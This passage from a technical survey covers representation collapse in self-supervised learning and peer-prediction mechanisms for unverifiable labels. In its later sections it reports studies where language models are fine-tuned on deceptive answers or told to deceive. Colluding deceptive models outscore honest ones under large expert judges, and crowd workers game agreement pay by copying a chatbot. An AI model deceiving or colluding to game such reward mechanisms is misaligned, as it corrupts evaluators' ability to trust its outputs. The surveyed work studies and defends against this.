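The variance penalty prevents complete collapse, and the covariance penalty prevents the simplest form of dimensional collapse. Neither penalty prevents the third case, an X-shaped distribution in which the first number determines the second except for its sign. Balestriero and LeCun use this example and prove more generally that matching a finite number of moments, such as means and variances, does not determine the whole distribution.

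Barlow Twins similarly requires each dimension to correlate perfectly with itself across the two views and not at all with the other dimensions. These statistics become unreliable in small batches, and a single item has no variance to measure.

A badly designed covariance objective can also fail to pull matching views together. Huang describes one that measures distances relative to the covariance of the same batch. For centered vectors, the average squared distance from zero then always equals the number of dimensions, so the term meant to pull matching views together is constant and gives no training signal.

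**Fixing the distribution.** LeJEPA requires the vectors to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this distribution minimizes the worst-case error over later tasks, under certain assumptions. Their penalty, SIGReg, projects the vectors onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution:

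N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

Here N is the batch size, φ(t) is the average of e^(itx) over the projected values x, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. With the weight e^(−t²/2) from their code, the objective heavily penalizes complete collapse. A batch of 256 zero vectors scores about 105, while 256 vectors drawn from the target distribution score about 1.06 on average.

SIGReg is much weaker against dimensional collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 vectors that used only some of 64 dimensions, then adjusted them to score as well as possible. SIGReg accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32.

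The problem is sampling noise. Missing dimensions make the variance differ between directions, but so does chance in a batch of 256 vectors. When the vectors span only 48 of 64 dimensions, the two effects are about the same size. Testing more directions did not help, but SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional vectors when the batch size was 1,024.

Das and Chaudhari also found that LeJEPA's vectors were far from isotropic throughout training, which they don't consider a defect in itself. The prediction loss favors shorter vectors for ambiguous images, which conflicts with the Gaussian target because a Gaussian vector's length is independent of its direction. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls lengths and angles separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet, it reached the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs. Uneven variation in a representation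 can therefore be useful structure rather than partial collapse.

### Stop-gradient

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, avoided collapse without any of these penalties. Their method, SimSiam, passes one view's vector through a predictor and compares the result p with the other view's vector z:

L = ½D(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½D(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

D is the negative cosine similarity between p and z. Stop-gradient treats z as a fixed target, so training does not adjust the encoder to bring z closer to p. A constant vector reaches the lowest possible loss, −1, with or without stop-gradient.

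A classifier trained on SimSiam's representations was 67.7% accurate on ImageNet. Without stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1 and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. Without the predictor, accuracy was also 0.1%, because the two halves of the loss together then update the model in the same direction as training without stop-gradient.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, explain how training can avoid collapse even when the collapsed solution remains an optimum. In their model, training directly adjusts a vector for each item and each class, without a neural network. The loss is the squared distance between items and their classes. If each item belongs to only one class, the classes stay apart. Collapse begins when a fraction r of the items is paired with every class. These items represent ones that a network can't tell apart.

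Suppose there are two classes, at +1 and −1, and each shares 5% of its items with the other. The shared items settle halfway between the classes, at 0. The first class then moves to the average of its items, which is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Its unshared items move to 0.95 as well, so the next average is about 0.90. After 100 such rounds, the class is at about 0.006.

Items fit their classes quickly, but the classes approach each other at a rate proportional to r, so performance can improve before it collapses. In an experiment with handwritten digits, training accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept decreasing.

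Now add a predictor that multiplies every vector by w, and apply stop-gradient. Each item moves until w times its vector matches its class, and each class moves until w times its vector matches the average of its items. With w = √0.95, or about 0.975, the classes can remain at +1 and −1:

- The first class's own items rest at 1/0.975 = 1.026.
- The shared items rest at 0.
- The average is 0.95 × 1.026 = 0.975, which is exactly w times the class's vector.

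The predictor already accounts for the 5% shrinkage, so training can stop there. Without stop-gradient, the targets would also move toward the predictions, and Yao, Li and Liu prove that training could then stop only at collapsed solutions.

The shared items keep the loss above zero when training settles with the vectors separated, while setting every vector to zero would still reduce the loss to zero. Stop-gradient thus allows training to settle with the vectors separated, but does not guarantee that they will stay that way. Yao, Li and Liu warn that occasional runs can still collapse, especially if training is long. Their proof assumes a linear predictor.

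### Slowly updated copies

BYOL combines stop-gradient with a second encoder that produces the targets. This encoder is a slow copy of the first, with weights that are a moving average of the first encoder's past weights. BYOL's developers initially reported 0.3% accuracy without the slow copy, but later reached 66.9%, still without it, by increasing the predictor's learning rate tenfold. SimSiam has no slow copy, so the copy may improve accuracy but isn't necessary to prevent collapse.

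De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analyze its effect in a linear JEPA whose vectors are all close to zero. In each direction, a driving force γ makes small differences between vectors grow, and a decay force σ makes them shrink. The growth rate λ satisfies

λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0

where μ = γ/σ and β is the speed at which the copy follows the encoder. A positive growth rate exists only if μ is greater than 1, whatever the value of β. For example, with σ = 1 and μ = 2, the growth rate is 0.41 when β = 1 and 0.08 when β = 0.1. The copy's speed therefore affects how quickly the vectors move away from collapse, but not whether they do.

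Starting with a smaller predictor affects whether representations collapse, because it reduces decay more than drive. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data. The analysis covers only early training, so it can't rule out a later collapse.

### Effective rank

Researchers often look for dimensional collapse with the effective rank. They compute the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which measure its size along different directions, and divide each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The effective rank is

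exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

| Singular values | Shares | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 each | 4.0 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 |

The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because no singular value is zero. The effective rank shows that one direction dominates the second set. It doesn't show how large the differences between items are, since dividing every singular value by a million leaves the shares unchanged. It also doesn't show whether the directions contain the information the user needs.

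### A healthy rank and no useful information

In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained a JEPA on 57,903 scientific papers, each divided into parts such as claims, methods and results. The model had to predict the vector of a hidden part from the paper's other parts. By the usual standards, the representation did not collapse. Its effective rank was between 18 and 47 out of 128, and a linear probe trained with correct labels identified which of 488 fields a paper belonged to with 87.1% accuracy.

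They then used each prediction to search for the hidden part among those of all the papers. A perfect ranking would recover about 14.4 bits of information, but the model recovered 0.00. The model did not use the available information, since averaging the input features of the visible parts, with no training, recovered 14.28 bits, and an ordinary keyword search recovered 14.34.

The trained vectors mostly encoded each part's type, such as method or result. Type accounted for 99.61% of their variance and the identity of the paper for 0.39%, compared with 0.40% and 86.05% in the input features. Rabby and Auer prove that this solution is a global optimum. If the target encoder gives every method one vector and every result another, a predictor that receives the missing part's type can achieve zero loss. The vectors are constant within each type but differ between types, so a test for complete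 collapse will not detect the problem.

The predictions had an effective rank of only 1.9, so measuring their rank as well as that of the stored vectors would have exposed the failure without labels.

Pushing items apart did not help at first, because the model could rule out most wrong answers by their type alone. When Rabby and Auer also subtracted each type's average from the targets, the model recovered 14.38 bits. Returning to a squared-error loss while keeping the other changes reduced this to 0.31 bits, even though the training loss was almost zero.

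All of these results come from one collection of papers, and the researchers' version of Graph-JEPA did not match the original's published scores on other data. The score after the repair also does not show that the model learned scientific reasoning, because an average of the input features did nearly as well.

### Protecting the projector but not the encoder

Many systems put a small network called a projector after the encoder and apply the anti-collapse penalty to its output. Users usually discard the projector after training and keep the encoder. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SADL* that applying the penalty there can leave the encoder unprotected from collapse.

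Some projectors use batch normalization, which subtracts the batch average. Suppose a batch has two items, and the encoder gives them the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1). The difference between these vectors accounts for only about 0.01% of their total squared length. After the subtraction they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which look well separated. Adding the same vector to both encoder outputs would not change the projector's output, so a penalty on that output cannot correct the large shared part, (100, 0).

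Sun and colleagues measured this in LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts the results of actions in simulated control tasks. At the start of training, differences between items made up about 0.01% of the encoder's output, as in the example. After one epoch with SIGReg on the projector, they made up only 3% to 5%.

Sun and colleagues define collapse as a share below 5%. By the end of training, five of ten seeds had collapsed and the other five had degraded. Their remedy penalizes the encoder whenever its variation falls below that of the projector's output. With this penalty, none of the ten seeds collapsed or degraded, and the average success rate after one epoch rose from 31.9% to 65.0%.

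The 50% collapse rate depends partly on numerical details. With a different implementation of the same attention calculation, none of the ten seeds collapsed, but all degraded. Where the penalty is applied may matter more than whether it is adaptive. In a related control model, an ordinary variance and covariance penalty applied directly to the encoder prevented collapse in all 15 runs, and its best success rate was 94.8%, compared with 95.4% for the adaptive method.

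The experiments also show that effective rank can be misleading. Without a penalty, all ten runs of LeWorldModel collapsed, yet the encoder's effective rank was 69, compared with 53 in the healthy runs. The remaining differences between the encoder's outputs were so small that the calculation was measuring rounding errors, which spread evenly over many directions. Users should therefore check the absolute size of the variation, or its share of the total, before interpreting the effective rank.

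### Applying the remedies to labels

Training a probe on a language model's activations can't cause representation collapse, because the activations stay fixed. Collapse becomes a risk when training changes the model.

Stop-gradient and DeepCluster's similar practice of holding the labels fixed while the network trains both change how training proceeds but leave the constant solution optimal. Such remedies are less dependable for a label search, because if a constant labeling has the highest score, a more thorough search is more likely to find it. The score or the permitted labelings therefore have to change.

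A variance penalty can transfer to true/false labels if the user adjusts its threshold. If true is 1 and false is −1, the labels' standard deviation is 2√(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of true labels. It is 1 for an equal split, 0.6 when 90% are true and about 0.2 when 99% are. VICReg's usual threshold of 1 would push toward equal groups, but a threshold of 0.6 would allow any share of true labels from 10% to 90% without preferring one. The user would need to know only that each class contains at least a tenth of the items. None of these studies tested such a threshold on true/false labels.

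Other remedies don't suit true/false labels. Pushing every item apart makes no sense with only two labels, since many items should have the same one. A single true/false label has only one dimension, so there are no covariances to penalize and the effective rank is uninformative.

The Graph-JEPA failure has a counterpart in labeling. In a dataset that mixes math solutions with political statements, a program could label all the solutions "True" and all the statements "False". The labels would vary across the dataset but not within either type. Counting the labels separately for each type would reveal this.

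None of the remedies determines which side of a split is true and which is false. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that a suitable JEPA can recover the hidden variables behind its data, but only up to their order and a reversible transformation of each one. Exchanging true and false is one such transformation. This ambiguity rarely matters in representation learning, because people usually train a classifier on the vectors afterwards with correct labels, but label-free labeling has no such step.

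## Paying people or models for agreement

A coherence score can also determine what people earn. Peer prediction pays raters for reports that nobody can check, basing each payment on how a report compares with other raters' reports. Raters can then choose the reports that pay best, and giving the same answer every time may pay more than reporting honestly.

A rater's signal is what they privately observe, such as whether an image looks violent, and their report is what they submit. A strategy specifies the report for each possible signal. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per rater, in which no rater can raise their expected pay by changing only their own strategy. In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports don't depend on the signals, so it is a degenerate solution that no single rater has a reason to leave.

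### Output agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two raters when their reports match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players described the same image and scored when their descriptions matched. The game paired players at random and banned some words to make collusion harder.

Suppose two raters independently judge yes/no items, half of which are truly "yes", and each rater is right 80% of the time. Both are right on 64% of the items and both are wrong on 4%, so honest reports agree 68% of the time. If both raters always say "yes", they agree 100% of the time.

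Reporting honestly and always saying "yes" are both equilibria. A rater who sees "yes" expects an honest partner to report "yes" with probability 0.68, so honesty is the best response. If the partner always says "yes", the best response is to say "yes" too.

Honesty stops being an equilibrium when one answer is much more common than the others. If the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of items, a rater who sees "no" should expect an honest partner to say "yes" 62% of the time, so reporting "yes" pays better. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to write "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

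The original peer prediction mechanism (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) fixes this second problem. The designer converts each report into a forecast of the probability that the partner will say "yes", then pays the rater by scoring that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the 90% example, a report of "yes" becomes a forecast of 78% and a report of "no" becomes 62%. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. With that score, a rater who sees "no" expects 0.53 for reporting "no" and 0.47 for reporting "yes", so honesty is an equilibrium again.

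But always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, and it pays 0.91, compared with an average of 0.63 for answering honestly. The designer also has to know the class balance and the raters' accuracy to calculate the forecasts.

With two raters and a single yes/no item, a better payment formula can't solve this problem if the mechanism asks only for the raters' signals. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that whenever such a mechanism makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

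### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed this problem in 2013 by asking each rater about several items. Their mechanism pays 1 if the two raters agree on a shared item, then subtracts 1 if the first rater's report on a second item matches the other rater's report on a third. Raters who agree only because they favor the same answer will agree just as often on unrelated items, so the payment and the deduction cancel on average.

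The table shows expected pay when half the items are "yes" and each rater is right 80% of the time.

| Strategies | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one always says "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both reverse their reports | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
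| One honest, one reverses | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both follow an irrelevant feature that half the items have | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The constant strategy is still an equilibrium, but it now pays less than honesty with as few as two raters and three items. The mechanism has flip symmetry, meaning that two raters who both swap "yes" and "no" earn as much as two honest ones.

The raters must not know which items the program will use for the subtraction. They also must see the items in different random orders, or they could agree to say "yes" on odd-numbered items and "no" on even-numbered ones.

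Randomizing the order of the items doesn't help if the raters coordinate on a feature of the items themselves. If half the images are in black and white, two raters who say "yes" to exactly those images earn 0.50, almost three times the pay for honesty. Here the payment rewards a split on the wrong feature. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and mention a proposal to check a random fraction of the reports against ground truth.

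The reward for honesty also shrinks as the classes become less balanced. If a share s of the items is "yes", the pay for honest answers is 0.72 × s(1 − s), which is 0.18 for balanced items, 0.065 when 90% are "yes" and 0.007 when 99% are. If raters value the effort of looking at an item carefully at 0.01, the pay at 99% is too low to make up for it. The designer can multiply all payments by a constant to cover the effort, and an uninformed rater will still earn zero on average.

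### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, raters can gain by treating similar answers as the same. Suppose a quarter of the photographs in a dataset look like apes to a rater, a quarter like monkeys and half like birds. The table gives the probability of each pair of signals.

| | Second rater sees ape | Second rater sees monkey | Second rater sees bird |
|---|---|---|---|
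| First rater sees ape | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| First rater sees monkey | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| First rater sees bird | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Two honest raters agree on 70% of shared items and 37.5% of unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.325. If both report "ape" for every ape and monkey, they agree on 88% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn more, 0.38, by not distinguishing apes from monkeys.

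Shnayder and colleagues repair this with the correlated agreement mechanism. For each pair of answers i and j, it uses

Δᵢⱼ = P(i and j) − P(i) × P(j)

where P(i and j) is the probability that the first rater sees i and the second sees j. The mechanism counts two reports as agreeing whenever Δ is positive for that pair. Here Δ is 0.09 − 0.0625 = 0.0275 for ape and monkey, so that pair now counts as agreement. Honest raters then earn 0.38, the same as raters who merge the two labels.

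Shnayder and colleagues call a payment mechanism informed truthful if no set of strategies pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the signals pays strictly less. Some strategies that use the signals, such as giving apes and monkeys the same label, can still tie with honesty.

The simpler mechanism guarantees that honesty pays best only if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the partner. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more. Correlated agreement doesn't require this condition, but it does require knowing which pairs of answers have a positive Δ. With many items, the program can estimate these pairs from the reports, but the guarantee is then approximate.

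### Why relabeling can't lose

Reversed reports earned as much as honest ones in the yes/no example, and a better payment rule can't always prevent this. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that for a large class of mechanisms and any consistent relabeling of the answers, there is some setting in which reporting the relabeled answers pays at least as much as reporting the true ones.

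Two datasets show why. In the first, 70% of the items are "yes", and in the second, 30% are. Raters are equally accurate on both. Honest raters on the first dataset produce the same pattern of reports as raters on the second who reverse every answer, with 62% "yes". Likewise, honest raters on the second produce the same pattern as reversing raters on the first, with 38% "yes".

The mechanism's payments depend only on the reports, so it has to pay the same for the same pattern. For honest reporting to earn the most, the 62% pattern must pay more than the 38% pattern on the first dataset and less on the second. No payment rule can do both without information about which dataset is in use.

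A designer who knows how common each signal is can break the tie if one is more common than the other. Kong and colleagues do this for yes/no signals by modifying peer prediction so that honesty generally pays strictly more than every other equilibrium, including the constant and reversed ones.

Without that knowledge, a mechanism can at best make honesty pay more than every strategy except relabelings of the answers, which pay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck achieve this among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Their Disagreement Mechanism asks each rater for an answer and a prediction of the others' answers. It pays individuals for agreeing but pays the group for disagreeing, so raters who collude to agree reduce everyone's pay.

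Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelings unnatural and risky, because many people would have to coordinate on one and would gain nothing. This argument applies less well to a program that chooses every label itself than to a crowd of strangers, since the program can reverse all the labels without coordinating with anyone.

### Three reference reports and self-resolving markets

Adding raters can also make constant answers less attractive when a designer can ask about only one item. Jurca and Faltings compare each report with three others. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues used two such payment rules in an experiment where players reported which of two candies they had received.

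| Other players reporting M&M's | Rule A: pay for "M&M's" | Rule A: pay for "gummy bears" | Rule B: pay for "M&M's" | Rule B: pay for "gummy bears" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Under rule A, unanimity is no longer an equilibrium, because if all four players say "M&M's", each earns 0.80 and could earn 0.90 by switching. But an uninformative equilibrium remains in which three players always say "M&M's" and the fourth always says "gummy bears". Under rule B, unanimity is still an equilibrium, but players earn only 0.15 from it, compared with an expected 0.50 from honesty.

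A different solution lets raters see earlier reports and pays them for improving on those. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, because the last forecaster has seen the most information. If r is the final forecast, q the forecaster's own and q′ the one just before it, the payment is

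r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 in a market that closes at 0.8 earns about 0.17. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because they forecast too close to the end for the final forecast to be a fair test of theirs.

Everyone can still agree to forecast 0.99 whatever they know. The first forecaster would then earn about 0.64 for moving the market from an opening forecast of 0.5, and the rest would earn nothing because no later forecast improves on the one before. Honesty is also an equilibrium if the forecasters have the same prior beliefs, their private information is independent given the outcome, and enough forecasters come between each paid forecaster and the last one.

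### What people did when researchers paid them

Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will choose. Gao and colleagues studied which one people choose in a Halloween game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The players took the part of children visiting one of two equally likely types of house, where 20% or 70% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was, with the option to claim either kind. The players couldn't communicate, but they saw what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

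In the first two versions, the program compared each player with one other player chosen at random. The next two used rules A and B. Each version had 103 or 104 complete games of 20 or 30 rounds.

| Version | Expected pay for honesty | Pay in the uninformative equilibrium | Games that reached it | Games that reached honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 | about 46% | about 5% |
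| Both matches pay the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Rule A | 0.90 | 1.50 for three players, 0.90 for one | under 5% | none |
| Rule B | 0.50 | 0.15 | under 2% | none |

In the second version, players chose gummy bears because 55% of the candies were gummy bears. Some said in the exit survey that they had coordinated on the candy the others were more likely to have. Rules A and B kept players away from the uninformative equilibria, but only 20% of players under rule A and 16% under rule B were honest throughout.

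In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 0.90 per round, and two thirds were honest throughout. For this task, paying for agreement was worse than paying a flat rate regardless of accuracy.

However, the setup favored flat pay. Looking at a candy takes no effort, so players had nothing to gain from laziness. Kong and colleagues note that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, and Lehmann adds that many rounds with visible results made coordination easy to learn. A rating task that takes real work and hides the other reports could produce different results.

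Other experiments have had better results, but few of them gave people an easy way to collude. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Faltings and others in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. That study had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one without talking.

Lehmann's review describes several more:

- Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Those whose pay depended on matching a reference group were significantly more accurate than people with flat pay, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the actual outcomes. But the reference group consisted of expert forecasters whose own pay depended on accuracy, so participants could not collude with it.
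- Two trials of a mechanism called the Peer Truth Serum, one on grading in a real class and one on self-reports by online workers, found small but significant improvements in data quality.
- Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognized, including some invented ones. They scored the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks for a person's own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. People who saw their scores after each question, without any explanation, claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on.

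In many studies of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told participants that honesty would maximize their pay. When Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate, they said 77% on average. People who had to make the donation gave 44%, and people who were told that honesty paid best said 47%. Such results show that telling people honesty pays makes their answers more honest, but the payment formula itself may have contributed nothing. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these mechanisms is limited and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend them for practical use.

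### When the raters use chatbots

Crowd workers can now coordinate without contact by copying labels from the same language model. Suppose that half the items are "yes" and the model is right on 90% of them. Two workers who copy its answers agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so the mechanism of Dasgupta and Ghosh pays them 0.50, while two honest workers who are right 80% of the time earn 0.18.

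*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes that the employer also label the items with a language model and reward only the agreement that these labels don't explain. In the example, the program would compare workers separately on the items the model labels "yes" and those it labels "no". Workers who copied the model give the same answer to every item in a group, so they agree as often on unrelated items as on related ones and earn zero. In the "yes" group, 90% of the items are truly "yes", so honest workers earn 0.065. By symmetry, they earn the same in the "no" group.

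The protection works only if the employer's labels account for nearly all of what the copied labels have in common. If the workers use a different model with its own characteristic mistakes, the employer will still pay them for some of their agreement.

### Peer prediction for language models

Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote of its own samples is a form of output agreement. Subtracting agreement between answers to different problems would reduce the reward for a constant answer to zero, but it would not stop a model from settling on a different wrong answer for each problem.

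Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use this kind of subtraction to evaluate written responses, such as summaries and translations. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both came from the same source document. The score is the model's accuracy on matching pairs plus its accuracy on mismatched pairs, minus one. Accuracies of 90% and 70%, for example, give a score of 0.60. If every response is the same stock text, matching and mismatched pairs look alike and the score is zero.

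Robertson and Koyejo also altered responses to mislead the evaluator. Their measure still separated faithful from problematic content with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for language models that judged quality directly. They acknowledge that their guarantee can fail if the responses share unhelpful material. For example, two summaries that both repeat the document's reference number would be easy to match even if both were bad.

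In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward three language models for judging whether another model's answers are correct. They divide the questions into two sets. For each set and each pair of judges, a two-by-two table records how often the pair gave each combination of reports. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants. Each determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts.

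With proportions instead of counts, each determinant for the raters with 80% accuracy is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, so their expected pay is proportional to 0.09² = 0.0081. A judge that always gives the same verdict produces a row of zeros in each table, so each determinant is zero and the judge earns nothing.

Taking the product introduces a weakness that Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler mechanism doesn't have. If only one judge reverses its reports, both determinants become −0.09, but their product is still 0.0081. The judge therefore loses nothing by reversing, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism would pay it −0.18. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges start near a truthful policy and restrict their updates to stay close to it, so the starting point, not the payments, determines whether the reports are truthful or reversed.

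After ten rounds of updates, majority-vote accuracy was 70.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was 87.0% compared with 78.0%. Part of the gain came from weaker judges catching up with the strongest one, which had already scored 62.7% and 82.9% on its own. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

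### Training on peer prediction scores

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train a model as well as to evaluate models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, usually smaller model called the expert tries to predict each answer. A source's reward for helping to predict a target's answer is

log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

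Both probabilities come from the expert. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, as long as the models and the expert have the same prior beliefs about the answers.

That assumption excludes constant answers. If all the models answer "7" to every question and the expert's predictions account for this, the expert already gives "7" a probability of 1, so seeing another "7" adds nothing and the reward is zero. Suppose instead that the expert is an ordinary language model whose predictions don't account for this. It might give "7" a probability of 1% at first and 90% after seeing another model answer "7". Each answering model would then receive a reward of ln 90, or about 4.5, for a worthless answer. An expert that kept learning from the models' answers would fix this.

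The training experiment started with a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, which had lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Preferences from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The pairs were fixed before training, so the model could not search for new answers that would exploit the expert.

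Small experts also did better in evaluation. The correlation between a response's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. For models that judged quality directly, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.24 at the same sizes. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer by itself, while a weak one relies on what the source tells it, so a misleading source does more damage and scores lower. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

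The theorems cover a single model that deviates, not a group that colludes. To test groups, Qiu, Carroll and Allen instructed one, two or three of four participants to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to deception on its own generally lowered its score. These groups gave deceptive answers to each question, which is a different failure from giving the same answer to every question.

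## Estimating labeler accuracy when true and false can be exchanged

If several people label the same items and make their mistakes independently, a statistician can estimate each person's accuracy from how often they agree, and then work out which labels are probably correct. But a second solution, in which every inferred label is reversed and the good labelers are rated as bad ones, fits the same data equally well.

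### Hidden labels and error tables

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced the standard model in 1979. They wanted to study how clinicians reach different diagnoses from the same medical chart, according to *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013). In their model, the correct answer for each item is a latent variable, meaning nobody observes it. Each labeler has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true class. The model also assumes conditional independence, so among items of the same true class, one labeler's answer gives no information about another's.

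*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes how Dawid and Skene estimated the tables with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error tables and class shares to calculate how probable each true class is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the tables and the class shares.

Data programming (2016) applies the same idea to rules and programs instead of people. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an analyst searching television footage for interviews with the politician Bernie Sanders. The analyst could combine a face detector with a program that looks for Sanders's name in the captions, and either source may abstain. A latent-variable model estimates how accurate the sources are and combines their votes into labels, which developers use to train an ordinary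 classifier.

Nothing in these models fixes the names of the hidden classes. Exchanging two names, along with the matching rows in every error table, doesn't change the probability of the recorded answers. K classes can be named in K! ways, so each solution belongs to a set of K! equivalent ones. The set has 2 solutions for two classes, 6 for three, and 3,628,800 for ten. The two-class case is the flip symmetry of earlier sections.

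### Three labelers and two solutions

Suppose three labelers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on a dataset with equal numbers of true and false items. If "true" is coded as +1 and "false" as −1, a labeler's answer times the correct answer is +1 when the labeler is right and −1 when the labeler is wrong. The average of this product is the labeler's strength, a, which equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The three strengths are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A labeler who guesses at random has a strength of 0, and one who does worse than chance has a negative strength.

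The strengths depend on the correct answers, so nobody can measure them directly. But anyone can multiply two labelers' answers and take the average. If their errors are independent, this average equals the product of their strengths. On balanced data it is also the correlation between their answers:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24

For example, the first two labelers agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, and the difference is 0.48. With three equations and three unknowns, Fu and colleagues can solve for each strength:

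a₁ = ±√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = ±0.8

The same method gives ±0.6 and ±0.4 for the other two labelers. The signs must all be the same, because reversing only one labeler's sign would make two of the correlations negative. That leaves two solutions, with accuracies of either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Comparing how often each pattern of answers occurs does not distinguish the two solutions either. In the first solution, the probability that all three labelers say "true" is half of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 plus half of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 25.5%. The second solution adds the same two numbers in the opposite order, and the two solutions likewise give equal probabilities for the other seven patterns. If the classes are unequal, the second solution also exchanges their shares, so a dataset with 90% true items appears to have 10%.

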